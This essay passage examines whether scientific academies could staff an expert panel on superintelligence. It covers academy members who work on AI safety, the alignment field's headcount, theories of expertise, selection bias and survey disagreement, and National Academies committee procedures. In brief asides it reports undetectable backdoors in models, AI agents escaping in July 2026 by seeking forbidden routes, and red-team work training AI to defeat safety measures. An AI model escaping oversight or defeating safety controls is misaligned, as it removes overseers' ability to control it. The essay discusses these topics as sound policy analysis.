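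| Geoffrey Hinton | Royal Society 1998, NAE (international) 2016, NAS (international) 2023 | Neural networks | Public warnings |
| Dan Jurafsky | NAS 2026 | Language processing by computer | Training methods, studies of sycophancy |
| Marta Kwiatkowska | Royal Society 2019 | Verifying systems that behave partly at random | Checking the reliability of neural networks |
| Stuart Russell | NAE 2025 | AI, including safety | Machines that learn what people want |
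| Ilya Sutskever | Royal Society 2022 | Deep learning | Co-led OpenAI's superintelligence alignment team |
| Philip Torr | Royal Society 2021 | Computer vision | Attacks that fool AI systems, and defences |
| Andrew Yao | NAS 1998, Chinese Academy of Sciences 2017 | Theory of computation | International statements on AI risk |

This list is certainly incomplete. Yao is the only person on it from a Chinese academy, which may reflect how little Chinese work reaches English-speaking readers. A looser definition would add members who study whether algorithms treat people fairly, such as Michael Kearns, whom the NAS elected in 2021. Requiring technical research on controlling AI would exclude Hinton and Yao, and perhaps Aaronson.

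None of the ten was clearly elected for alignment research. Russell comes closest, as the NAE honoured him for contributions to AI "including reasoning, probabilistic modeling, planning, safety, and education". He has argued that a machine should be uncertain about what people want, because it would then have a reason to ask them and to let them switch it off. That work is alignment research, but Russell also co-wrote the standard AI textbook and would surely have been a strong candidate without his work on alignment.

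Half of them had joined an academy before they took up the safety work they now do. Goldwasser had belonged to the NAS for 18 years when she and her colleagues showed in 2022 that whoever trains a model could hide a backdoor in it that no practical test would find. The result matters a great deal for certifying an AI by testing it. Goldwasser is a cryptographer and was not elected for knowledge of AI, so, as with Sutskever, the academy acquired the expertise by accident.

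An election date can be weak evidence of why members voted for someone. The NAS announced Hinton's election on 2 May 2023, the day after *The New York Times* reported that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. But his candidacy had been going through the ballots since the previous year, so the members were honouring his work on neural networks. The reasons for Bengio's election two years later are less clear. By then he had published the first full International AI Safety Report, and the NAS announcement gives no reasons, so some members may have had his safety work in mind.

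### Do engineers and international members widen the pool?

An academy could recruit a safety panel from beyond the NAS's voting members, so the small numbers above would matter less if other groups had many suitable people. Three of the NAS's 2,705 members are on the list: Aaronson, Goldwasser and Jurafsky. Its 557 international members add Bengio, Hinton and Yao, who gave up his US citizenship. The NAE's 2,890 members and international members add only Russell, because Goldwasser and Hinton are already counted through the NAS. The Royal Society would add Kwiatkowska, Sutskever and Torr.

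The objection is partly right. Including engineers and international members raises the number of safety authors in the two American academies from three to seven, and adding the Royal Society brings the total to ten. The wider pool helps more with machine learning in general, since a panel could recruit Manning, Bartlett and several others from within the academies.

But the pool is also much larger. The two American academies have 6,152 memberships between them, so seven safety authors are about one in 880. The number of separate people is lower, because many scientists belong to both. The National Academy of Sciences (2026) listed seven of its own members in that year's NAE class, including the computer scientist Piotr Indyk, and Lydia Kavraki joined both academies in 2025. Correcting for the overlap would still leave safety authors at well under 1% of members. If the list had missed nine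 out of every ten safety authors, the true number would be 70, or a little over 1%.

A study committee would be hard to form from these seven. Bengio, Hinton and Russell signed the Statement, which opponents of a prohibition would hold against any panel built around them. Yao works in Beijing, which would make him a difficult choice for a study commissioned by the US government. The other three, Aaronson, Goldwasser and Jurafsky, did not make their careers in alignment. They are also the only ones of the seven who can vote on the next alignment researcher nominated to the NAS.

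## Who works on alignment, and whether they are experts on superintelligence

An academy could not fill a panel on superintelligence from the ten or so members who have worked on AI safety, so most of its alignment knowledge would have to come from outside experts. Alignment research is a small, young field, and its size depends on who counts as an alignment researcher.

### Size and employers

The most detailed headcount is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a post on LessWrong, an online forum where many researchers discuss alignment. It lists 67 active organisations that do technical research on AI safety and estimates that they have 604 full-time staff in total, compared with the author's estimate of about 300 in 2022. A separate list of groups working on AI policy, governance and advocacy totals about 500 people. Technical AI safety is slightly broader than alignment, because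 it includes testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting them from attackers.

The table sorts the author's list of technical organisations by type of employer.

| Employer | Estimated staff | Share | Largest groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI companies | 90 | 15% | Anthropic (40), Google DeepMind (30) |
| Government bodies | 51 | 8% | UK AI Security Institute (50) |
| Universities | 131 | 22% | Stanford Center for AI Safety (20) |
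| Nonprofits, small companies, training programmes and independent researchers | 332 | 55% | METR (31), Apart Research (30), Goodfire (29) |

METR tests what AI models can do, and Goodfire is a company that studies what happens inside them. Almost a quarter of the people in the last row work for organisations, such as Apart Research, that mainly train or host other researchers.

These estimates are rough. The author made an intuitive guess for each organisation based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications. One reader replied that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. Another pointed out that the author's revisions to earlier years had all been upward, which suggested that the current total was also too low and might need to rise by 50% to 100%, to between 900 and 1,200.

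The company figures are the least certain. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026), a Bloomberg column, roughly estimates the number of safety staff at the leading companies. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a commentary on the column, Olson counted about 373 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of a combined workforce of more than 11,000. About 200 of them were at OpenAI, whereas the forum post counted 15 there.

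Some of that gap must come from definitions. Mentat complains that nobody has defined what the 373 have in common, and the number could include people who stop chatbots from helping with fraud as well as people who study how to control a more capable system. Using Olson's number in the forum's list raises the total to about 890 and the frontier companies' share from 15% to 42%. So alignment is either a mainly independent field with a few company teams or a field in which companies are easily the largest employers, depending on which definition an academy adopts. This matters to a panel because a company salary is a financial tie.

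Publication counts avoid the problem of job titles but have other flaws. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. Between January 2020 and March 2025, the universities in its sample produced 438 papers on safety and reliability, and the companies produced 255 (37% of the total). Safety made up a larger share of the companies' work on generative AI (20%) than of the universities' (14%). The companies concentrated on alignment and testing and wrote little about what happens after a model's release.

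Some of the newest expertise has little public record. According to *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026), researchers leaving the big companies founded 29 private laboratories in two years, with $23 billion in combined funding. Ilya Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, is one of the best known. Only slightly more than half of the 29 had published any code.

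The field is also still growing quickly. In October 2026 LinkedIn reported that employers' demand for AI safety workers had risen 91% in a year, according to the Korean news report *성능 경쟁 커질수록 통제도 과제…'AI 안전' 인력 찾는 기업들* in Segye Ilbo. LinkedIn's category includes policy and product work as well as technical research, so the figure probably overstates the growth in alignment.

### Age, training and publications

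These headcounts do not include ages, but the growth rate is a good indication of how long people have worked in the field. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* puts the growth in technical staff at 21% a year. At that rate the field doubles in less than four years, so about half of its people have been doing this work for less time than that. Mathematicians elected to the NAS since 2000 were elected an average of 28 years after their first leading paper.

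Many newcomers arrive through short fellowships. The best known is MATS, which pairs new researchers with mentors from companies, nonprofits and government for 12 weeks. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* reports 446 fellows in four years and says that about 80% of alumni now work in AI safety or security. If so, roughly 350 people in a field of perhaps 600 to 1,200 trained at MATS. The 80% figure comes from a recruitment notice, and "security" may include much work besides alignment, but MATS has clearly shaped much of the field.

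Doctorates are common in AI research as a whole, where 71% of respondents to a large survey had one (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, *What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). A doctorate matters less for entering alignment. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists programmes open to people outside the usual academic and company pipelines, and most say applicants need neither a PhD nor earlier publications in machine learning.

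Many alignment researchers therefore lack the qualification that academy members take for granted in a colleague, but that does not make the entrants weak. MATS received about 2,200 applications for its summer 2026 cohort and made about 120 offers. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, which describes earlier cohorts, found that 49% of alumni were working or interning on alignment or on controlling AI systems. Another 29% were doing alignment research independently, without an institutional affiliation.

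Their publication lists are short. Of 106 alumni whose survey answers MATS analysed in 2026, about two-thirds had published something since the programme and a third had a paper at a top conference. More successful alumni were probably more likely to respond. Together, the programme's fellows have written more than 150 papers with over 7,400 citations and have a combined h-index of 37, meaning that 37 of their papers have at least 37 citations each. Jorge Hirsch, the physicist who invented the measure, found in 2005 that new NAS members in physics and astronomy had an average individual h-index of 44. Several hundred fellows therefore have a lower combined h-index than one typical new member in those fields, though citation habits differ between fields and the programme is young.

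Much of the field's work also appears in places that academies rarely look. Researchers post papers online before any journal has reviewed them, companies publish results on their own websites, and some influential arguments exist only on forums. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* compared Google DeepMind's index of papers with blog posts by OpenAI and Anthropic to estimate what share of each company's research concerned safety, but cautioned that the two kinds of source were not equivalent. Researchers have begun to publish more conventionally, though. Safety papers were almost unknown at the main machine learning conferences in 2019 and are now common there.

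Evan Hubinger, a lead researcher at Anthropic, followed the typical pattern. He adapted *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) from a document he had written for colleagues and posted it online as evhub. He thanked 19 people for discussing it, and readers left about a hundred comments. This is a kind of peer review, and probably a tougher one than many journals provide. Readers also reviewed the headcount and noticed that it listed one organisation twice. But no editor has vouched for either piece, and a biologist voting in an academy election would not know how to judge them.

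Both academies expect a long list of publications on the nomination form. A strong alignment researcher of 31 might have four conference papers with a dozen co-authors each, a company report that the whole team signed, and a forum essay that everyone in the field has read. The nominator would struggle to fill the list or to show which ideas were the candidate's own, and the best work might be confidential. The forms work well enough for recognising long records of established discovery, but they are little help in identifying who understands a field in which half the people are new.

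### What kind of expertise the question needs

Weak records on paper would matter less if alignment researchers were clearly the experts on superintelligence. Whether they are depends on what expertise means. *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), by the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, distinguishes two kinds. People with contributory expertise can do the work of a field. People with interactional expertise can't, but they can discuss it competently with those who do, usually after years of conversation with them.

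Collins tested the idea on himself. He had spent decades studying gravitational-wave physicists without doing the physics. He and a specialist answered the same written questions, and nine other physicists tried to tell them apart. Seven could not, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist. A panel member who knew alignment that well could ask useful follow-up questions and tell a mainstream view from an eccentric one, so not everyone on a panel needs to have trained a model.

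An eminent physicist starts with neither kind of expertise in alignment, but does have what Collins and Evans call referred expertise, an understanding of how research works that carries over from one field to another. It would help in chairing a panel, spotting weak statistics and knowing how long good experiments take. A physicist could also acquire interactional expertise, but that would take months of contact with specialists rather than a day of briefings, and a clever person risks feeling expert long before then. cleverhack lists one route, a paid Anthropic residency of six weeks to six months for established technical leaders, although it would create a tie to the company.

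Machine learning professors may work in a field close to alignment, and they vary in how much they know about alignment itself. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, most of them academics. Among the academics, 63% had never heard of scalable oversight, one of alignment's main research programmes, or had heard only the name. The figure was 30% for "the AI alignment problem" and 70% for instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek similar means, such as avoiding being switched off.

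The safety researchers in the survey, in turn, knew somewhat less than the academics about Markov random fields, a standard tool in statistical machine learning. The survey had a response rate of 10% and included only about ten safety researchers, and a professor who has never seen a term may grasp the idea within an hour. The results still give an academy reason to ask professors what they have read before treating a computer science professorship as a qualification in alignment.

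A company alignment researcher has contributory expertise on present systems and access to models that outsiders have never seen. Segye Ilbo describes an Anthropic job advertisement in which one sample project is to train an AI to defeat safety measures and then see how well existing defences hold up. Few people outside the companies can run that experiment on the most capable models. But a panel would also have to predict how companies behave under pressure. A researcher inside one company has seen that behaviour up close but has not studied it, so someone who investigates industrial accidents might be a better judge of it.

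These distinctions help in building a panel, but they are less help to a senator or a journalist who has to decide which panelist to believe. In "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that a novice could use without being able to judge the technical arguments directly. The table applies his tests to the same three people.

| Goldman's test | Eminent physicist | Machine learning professor | Company alignment researcher |
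|---|---|---|---|
| How well they argue against rivals | Clear, but may rely on analogy | Strong on how models work | Most detailed, hardest to check |
| How many other experts agree | Few peers study the question | Peers are divided | Many agree, but they often trained together |
| What qualified judges think of them | Highest honours, for physics | Strong record, for machine learning | Selective employer, few formal honours |
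| Interests and biases | Usually few | Sometimes grants or consulting | Salary and perhaps shares |
| Past record of being right | Excellent, in physics | Good on present models | Good on present models, untested beyond them |

No candidate does best on every test. The physicist does best on honours and independence, where a novice will probably look first, and worst on relevance. Goldman thought past record might be the novice's best evidence, because anyone can eventually check some expert claims. A layperson who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether a predicted eclipse happens.

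Alignment researchers have the beginnings of such a record. They had warned for years that an AI trained hard to reach a goal would look for forbidden ways to reach it, and OpenAI's agents did this when they escaped in July 2026. But a warning without a date or a probability is hard to score, and people who warn often enough will sometimes be right. A panel could ask its candidates for dated predictions about the next generation of models and see whose were accurate. That would take a year or two, and it would test knowledge of the next models, which may not carry over to superintelligence.

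The agreement test also needs care because, as Goldman pointed out, ten people who took their opinion from one teacher add little evidence beyond the teacher's own opinion. Alignment researchers share a few training programmes and forums, and they mostly write papers with one another. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) mapped co-authorship and found that over 80% of collaborations stayed within either the safety community or the AI ethics community, which concentrates on present harms such as bias. A few authors accounted for most of the links between the two. Agreement within either community is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the same number of people had formed their opinions independently.

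### Can anyone be an expert on something that does not exist?

A sceptic can reject all three candidates on the grounds that expertise comes from repeated practice with feedback, which nobody has had with superintelligence because nobody has built one. On this view, experience with weaker systems is no substitute. Superintelligence would be dangerous because it would be more capable than the people overseeing it, and no present system is. The Korea Times makes the point less formally, borrowing "nobody knows anything" from a screenwriter's remark about the film business.

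O'Donovan and colleagues object to surveys that ask AI researchers for the probability of human extinction, because the question assumes that researchers have special knowledge of the future. They also cite work in the sociology of technology which predicts that people closest to a technology will be less certain about it than people one step away. If that is right, being confident that superintelligence will be safe, or that it will be dangerous, should count slightly against a panelist.

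Alignment researchers reply that they already study the relevant mechanisms. Companies would probably train a superintelligence with methods descended from today's, and some of the failures that worry people already appear in current models. Researchers can also build scaled-down versions of the problem. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), the OpenAI team that Sutskever co-led had a small, old model supervise a much more capable one, to imitate humans supervising an AI cleverer than themselves. The stronger model outperformed its supervisor, but did worse than when it learned from correct answers. The experiment addresses the right question, though nobody knows whether the result would hold with humans as the weak supervisors.

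Evidence from present systems supports opposite conclusions, however. The Korea Times reports that newer models often do better than their predecessors on safety tests even as they become more capable, and a reader could extrapolate that trend to a safe superintelligence. In his essay, Hubinger calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" and says he would find it a close call whether to trust one of them or an average human to work out what is ultimately good, but he remains very worried about future models. So knowing present systems well does not tell anyone how far to extrapolate, and the best-informed people are extrapolating too. Singh also notes that tests can reveal failures but can't prove that no serious problem remains.

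Safety engineers have more experience assessing events that have not happened yet. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a study of the chance of a severe accident at a commercial power reactor. No large reactor of the kind it examined had then suffered a meltdown. The engineers broke an accident down into steps, such as a leaking pipe, a failed pump and an operator's mistake. They used ordinary industrial experience to estimate how often each step happened, then combined the estimates. The study found that small leaks mattered more than the giant pipe breaks that designers had concentrated on, and the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 began with a small leak. The study's exact odds were much less reliable. Reviewers concluded in 1978 that it greatly understated its uncertainty, and the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary.

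Experts on superintelligence might similarly identify the most likely ways for things to go wrong but badly misjudge the probabilities. Reactors are also easier to assess than a capable AI, which might recognise a test and behave well because of it. And engineers had decades of data on pumps and pipes, while the components of a superintelligence do not exist yet.

An academy may need less expertise to judge a safety argument than to forecast what a superintelligence would do. A structural engineer who has never seen a particular bridge design can still say that the builder has not shown it will stand. Similarly, a panel could find an unsupported step in a company's safety argument without being able to predict how a superintelligence would behave. The panel could reach a verdict of "not yet shown to be safe" by knowing present methods and their gaps, but a verdict of "safe" would require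 knowledge that perhaps nobody has. Some people dismiss warnings on the grounds that nobody is an expert on superintelligence, but that argument counts just as much against reassurance.

### Who chooses to work on alignment

Alignment researchers may be the best-informed people available, but they are not a random sample of informed people. Someone who thinks AI poses no great danger has little reason to spend a career trying to prevent it. An academy that asked these researchers how worried to be would therefore hear from people who had already formed a view on that when they chose their jobs.

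Field asked people how far they agreed with various statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the gaps were large.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

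Selection probably explains part of this. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came through a single fellowship in Cambridge that recruits people to work on AI risk. Funding may also contribute. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), a guide to the factions, says that effective altruists, members of a movement that wants to do the most good possible, generally fund AI safety research, and that many of them worry about human extinction. The gap is small on the last statement in the table, though. The groups disagree much more about whether people could handle a badly behaved AI than about how such an AI might develop.

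The objection applies to everyone else too. People who doubt the danger work on making AI more capable or on something else, so a panel of machine learning professors or company engineers would also be self-selected by opinion. This selection continues during careers, because each time someone leaves out of worry, the remaining staff are a little less worried on average. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 because he thought the companies were gambling with people's lives. Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google, where his team was working on faster and cheaper AI chips, because he thought AI was progressing too fast.

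Public statements also give a skewed picture of opinion inside AI companies. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz observes that company employees who discuss extinction risk in public tend to be former ones. He thinks cultural pressure inside the companies discourages current staff from speaking. He is an engaged critic of the industry, so his explanation calls for some caution, but an academy that relied on published opinions would hear too little from current staff, whether or not they are worried.

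Alignment researchers are also selected by whether they think the problem can be solved. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute did technical alignment work for two decades. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* records that research as ending in 2024 and lists the institute as an advocacy group from that year. People who conclude that nobody can solve alignment in time have a reason to stop doing research and start campaigning. Those who stay, especially at companies that intend to build superintelligence, tend to think that the danger is real but manageable. This matters for the Statement because a panel of company alignment researchers might overestimate both how dangerous superintelligence is by default and how well their own methods will work.

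People who already worry about AI are more likely to become alignment researchers, so a poll of those researchers is weak evidence about the size of the danger. This selection effect doesn't show that they are wrong, and it doesn't weaken their evidence and arguments. Nobody holds it against cancer researchers that they think cancer is serious, but we could tell from death rates if they were exaggerating, and alignment has no equivalent check yet.

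An opinion deserves extra weight when it goes against what you would expect from how the person came to the field. Hubinger's remark that present models are well aligned is more informative than the same remark from a company's marketing department. Scott Aaronson's regret at having avoided the subject for so long also deserves extra weight, because he did not enter the field out of fear.

Field also found that the people least familiar with alignment concepts were the least concerned. Reading the arguments may make people more concerned, or people who are already concerned may be more likely to read them. He tried to separate these explanations by randomly giving each participant one of four short texts and asking for their views before and after. The design was sensible, but with fewer than 30 people per text it could detect only a large shift, and reading one short text is a weak substitute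 for knowing the subject.

### How far qualified people disagree

Informed people in 2026 disagree, and the disagreement would remain even after a perfect correction for selection. In September, Hubinger put the odds of AI wiping out humanity within ten years above one in ten, CBS News reported. Max Tegmark told CBS that if companies raced without restraint to build billions of superintelligent robots, the chance of losing control in the next few decades was "way above 50%". Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and now leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, says the companies can't control the systems they have today. His group thinks superintelligence could arrive within one to ten years.

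Others see different dangers, or smaller ones. Yann LeCun thinks the biggest danger is a few companies controlling AI, because AI will shape the information people see (TVW). Darrell West, who studies technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told CBS News that AI would need years, if not decades, to match the full range of human skills. Texas Public Radio describes a school of thought that treats AI as a "normal technology" and rejects both utopian and catastrophic predictions. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist and former co-lead of Google's AI ethics team, belongs to a camp that wants more attention paid to the harm AI already does. The guide also names Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, as a leading opponent of calls for a slowdown. Nvidia sells AI chips, so Huang does badly on Goldman's test of interests, though he may still be right.

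People on both sides claim to be in the majority. Singh reports that Coxon told WIRED there was a consensus, presumably among the people he worked with, that the next year or two would be "crunch time for humanity". The editorial in The Korea Times said there was no consensus. Surveys should be able to settle who is right, but their questions differ.

| Survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
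| AI Impacts (2023) | 2,778 authors from major AI conferences and journals | Roughly 40% saw more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes |
| O'Donovan and colleagues (mid-2024) | 4,260 authors of AI preprints | 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry about AI |
| Field (published in 2025) | 111 people with machine learning experience | 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks |
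| Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence | 475 members | 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AI with general abilities |

Aaron Scher told TVW that the median researcher in the AI Impacts survey saw something like a 10% chance that AI "kills us all". According to Field's summary, roughly 40% of respondents gave a figure above 10%, so the median can't have been higher than 10% and may well have been lower. Scher's figure is defensible as a round number, but his wording is a little too stark, because the question, which O'Donovan and colleagues quote, also covered outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose power.

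The 3% figure is compatible with the AI Impacts result, although O'Donovan and colleagues present it as a corrective to the focus on long-term risk. Their survey asked what worried people most, and somebody who sees a 10% chance of catastrophe can still worry more about misuse, which is already happening. The researchers also counted worries about alignment and control separately, at 4%. The AI Impacts survey, theirs and Field's all took place before OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026, so they don't measure how much opinion has changed since.

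## How academies staff their study committees

Academies already rely on people they have not elected. According to the National Academies, about 6,000 experts volunteer for their projects each year, "including but not limited to elected members". An alignment researcher who joined a study committee as an outside expert would be one of many non-members contributing to academy projects.

Of the three American academies, only the medical one expects new members to be willing to sit on study committees, according to an older guide from the National Academies.

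### How many committee members are elected

The Royal Society publishes the better figures. In its 2016 diversity report, Fellows made up 457 of 1,093 committee members (42%). In 2023–24, Fellows or Foreign Members held 955 of the 2,458 places (39%) on its 111 committees, panels and working groups. The two reports may not cover the same committees, but outsiders were the majority in both.

The average combines committees with very different shares of Fellows. The 22 committees that award grants had 974 members, of whom only 54 were Fellows or Foreign Members. Fellows held roughly 60% of the places on the other committees. That figure includes the Sectional Committees, on which Fellows choose new Fellows, so the share on the Society's 23 science policy groups could be lower. The policy groups are the closest thing to a safety panel, but the Society does not give their figures separately.

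Bringing in outsiders has also made committees younger than the Fellowship. Fewer than a third of committee members answered the Society's survey, but of the 705 who did, 38% were under 55, whereas only 14% of Fellows were under 60. Only ten respondents were under 35, the age of many alignment researchers.

The National Academies do not seem to publish a similar share for the United States. But each report marks which committee members are elected academy members, so anyone can count them one report at a time.

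### Setting the question and finding candidates

Congress requested the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) in the 2021 defence authorisation act, and the National Science Foundation paid for it. Its committee is a useful example because Congress might request a study of superintelligence in the same way.

The National Academies' *Our Study Process* (2016) describes the usual next steps. Staff and members of a standing advisory board work with the sponsor on a statement of task, which lists the questions the committee must answer. The executive committee of the organisation's Governing Board must then approve the task, the work plan and the budget. It often asks for changes and sometimes rejects the study. Officers and council members of the three academies fill most seats on the Governing Board, so elected members can reject the questions a committee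 would study.

Staff use the wording of the task to decide what expertise the committee needs. A task that asked only whether a safe method exists would call for alignment researchers and computer scientists, while the Statement's question would also call for people who study how companies behave. Once everyone has agreed on the task and budget, the sponsor has no further control over the study.

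The standing board for computing helped to run the study of AI and work. When the report came out, the board had 11 members, four of them elected, and they included employees of Microsoft and Nvidia. Boards may matter less in future, since an agenda from the National Academies (2025) shows the Board on Life Sciences preparing to become a "program area" as part of a restructuring.

Staff then ask a wide range of people for names, and anyone can suggest a candidate, whether or not they are an academy member. Social Science Space's *NAS Announces Committee Studying Misinformation on Science* (2022) reported over 350 nominations for a committee of 14, or more than 25 per seat. A study of superintelligence would probably attract more nominations, some of them from organised campaigns for particular candidates.

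Staff cut the long list to a slate of nominees. Several levels of the organisation review it, and the president of the National Academy of Sciences gives final approval. The members elect the president from among themselves, so they have some indirect control. But a president who receives 14 names sees only the people the staff found. Jon Eisenberg, who directs the computing board, worked on the study of AI and work and on the two other AI projects described below. If a few people like him don't know which alignment researchers are good, the slate will be weaker, however distinguished the president is.

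### The five considerations

The National Academies' *Policy on Composition and Balance, Conflicts of Interest, and Independence for Committees* (2021) took effect on 7 September 2021. It applies to committees that develop findings, conclusions or recommendations, and lists five things to consider when choosing their members. The right-hand column applies each one to a hypothetical panel on superintelligence.

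| Consideration | What the policy asks for | On a superintelligence panel |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | All the knowledge the task requires, balanced among disciplines | Alignment researchers, plus people from fields such as safety engineering |
| Perspective | A suitable range of views, including new ones | Researchers who are worried and researchers who are not |
| Objectivity | Openness to learning that could change a member's mind | Signatories of the Statement could serve, with others to balance them |
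| Diversity | Variety in age, employment sector, location, ethnic origin and other characteristics | A reason to include younger people and staff of companies and nonprofits |
| Academy membership | Attention to "the importance of including members" | A reason to include some elected members, but no minimum number |

Academy membership is the last and weakest of the five considerations. The policy sets no quota for members and does not reserve the chair for one. It gives two reasons for including them: they add expertise, and their presence involves more members in the academies' work. Involving more members helps the academies more than it helps the report. For a superintelligence panel, the first four considerations would mostly favour outsiders, since so few members know the subject.

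The objectivity requirement would cause the most argument. Strong opinions don't disqualify anyone, nor do close ties to a group that has taken a strong position. Geoffrey Hinton could serve even though he signed the Statement, as long as he remained open to changing his mind. The policy adds that such an appointment may require other members with contrasting views, so choosing Hinton might mean also appointing someone like Yann LeCun. The policy gives no test for open-mindedness, so staff would have to decide whether a person who has argued one side for 20 years could still be persuaded.

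The policy also requires that members be able to work together to reach scientific consensus, which is sensible for a committee that has to finish a report. But if staff applied this requirement strictly in a divided field, they might leave out the people who disagree most, and the committee could then agree far more easily than the field does.

### From provisional appointment to release

The president's approval is provisional. The National Academies open a public comment period of 20 calendar days when they announce a committee, and again whenever they add a member. Federal advisory committee law covers these appointments. The comments help the organisation judge whether the committee has the expertise it needs and whether its members' views are balanced. An elected academy member has no more say at this stage than an AI company or a campaign group, and nobody outside the organisation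 can veto an appointment.

Provisional members declare their interests on a form, since a financial conflict normally rules a person out. They discuss balance and conflicts at their first meeting. The organisation can still change the committee at that point, before it gives formal approval.

The committee on AI and work met in person in March 2023 and held nine more meetings online. Committees usually hear evidence in public but deliberate in private, so that sponsors and interest groups can't influence the findings. The public receives only brief summaries of the closed meetings, with the names of those who attended. Elected members who sit on a committee take part on the same terms as outside experts, while the thousands of other members have no part in writing the report.

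Every committee member has the right to publish a dissent. This gives outside experts power, because a report on superintelligence would persuade few people if its only alignment researcher dissented. An elected member who thinks the outsiders are exaggerating can also dissent.

A draft then goes to independent reviewers. The nine who read the draft on AI and work included Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for arguing that AI is a "normal technology". Reviewers like these can widen the range of opinion a committee hears, but they have much less power than its members. The committee must answer their comments but need not agree with them. The comments stay confidential and the reviewers do not see the final draft, so readers cannot infer Clark's opinion of the report from his role as a reviewer.

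Elected members have more influence again at the end, when one or two overseers, sometimes called monitors, check that the committee has taken the comments seriously. For the report on AI and work, the overseers were Daron Acemoglu, an economist in the National Academy of Sciences, and Elsa Garmire of the National Academy of Engineering. Across the three AI projects in this section, four of the five overseers were elected members. After the committee and the organisation's officials approve the report, it goes to the sponsor, who cannot suggest changes, and then to the public.

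So elected members have most control over the question, the approval of the slate and the final check. Staff have most control over who gets on the slate, and the committee decides what the report says. An academy could fill a committee largely with outside experts without changing any of this.

### A rapid consultation on cybersecurity

Full studies are slow, so the National Academies also publish shorter documents called rapid expert consultations. One of these, *Implications of Recent Advancements in Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity* (Bliss, England and Vigna, 2026), examined how AI is changing the contest between hackers and defenders. The National Academies released it on 24 June 2026, with money from a family fund that pays for quick responses to new problems.

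Paul England is the only one of its three authors who belongs to an academy, the National Academy of Engineering. Nadya Bliss works at Arizona State University and Giovanni Vigna at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Five staff members helped with research, editing and writing.

The authors also consulted outside experts. According to the project's web page, the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), expert input and technical literature would inform the work. The National Academies thanked five people for their input, including Dawn Song, a Berkeley computer scientist who works on security and machine learning, and Peter Weinberger of Google. The others came from a federal health research agency, a foreign policy think tank and the Texas Cyber Command. The authors also discussed the subject with the National Academies' standing forum on cyber resilience.

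Five more people reviewed the draft, including Hyrum Anderson of the company Security Superintelligence Labs, though the task did not cover superintelligence. As with a full study, the National Academies neither asked the reviewers to endorse the conclusions nor showed them the final draft. Susan Curry, an elected member of the National Academy of Medicine whose field is public health, oversaw the review. Her job was to make sure that the authors had considered the comments, which doesn't require expertise in hacking. A study of superintelligence could also have subject experts review the draft and someone from another field oversee the review.

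The consultation shows that an academy can quickly bring in current expertise, from companies as well as universities, with very few elected members. But the document has less authority than a consensus study. Its authors alone are responsible for the content, whereas a consensus study represents the position of the National Academies. The statement of task also ruled out formal findings, conclusions, recommendations and policy advice, so the composition policy appears not to apply to the choice of authors.

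In practice, information and advice were hard to separate. The news release said that the baseline level of cybersecurity across society "must rise", which reads like a recommendation. Journalists and politicians might treat a quick consultation on superintelligence as the academies' verdict, even though three people wrote it and the academies had not adopted it.

### Two committees on AI

The National Academies' two consensus studies from 2025 are closer to what a superintelligence panel would produce. One is the study of AI and work. The other is *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), which the Department of Defense commissioned under an executive order on AI. Its committee examined how AI could help biologists and how someone might misuse it to make biological weapons.

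The table counts the members of both committees. Elected members are those the reports mark as belonging to one of the three academies. Machine learning specialists are people whose official biographies describe AI or machine learning as a main part of their research or job. Company employees include anyone with a current post at a business, even if they also have a university job.

| Report | Committee | Elected members | Machine learning specialists | Company employees |
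|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI and work | 10 | 4 (Horvitz, Katz, Mitchell, Veloso) | 3 (Horvitz, Mitchell, Veloso) | 3 (Horvitz, Richardson, Veloso) |
| AI in the life sciences | 12 | 1 (Malin) | 4 (Jackson, Jana, Shehu, Titus) | 5 (Boyle, Howard, Jackson, Kuhn, Titus) |
| Both | 22 | 5 (23%) | 7 (32%) | 8 (36%) |

Some of the classifications are debatable. Bradley Malin co-directs an AI centre at Vanderbilt University but works mainly on the privacy and analysis of medical data. Counting him as a specialist would raise their number to eight. Jens Kuhn is a virologist who works at a government laboratory through a contractor, and not counting him as a company employee would lower their number to seven. Neither change affects the main result that more than three-quarters of the people who wrote these reports were outside experts.

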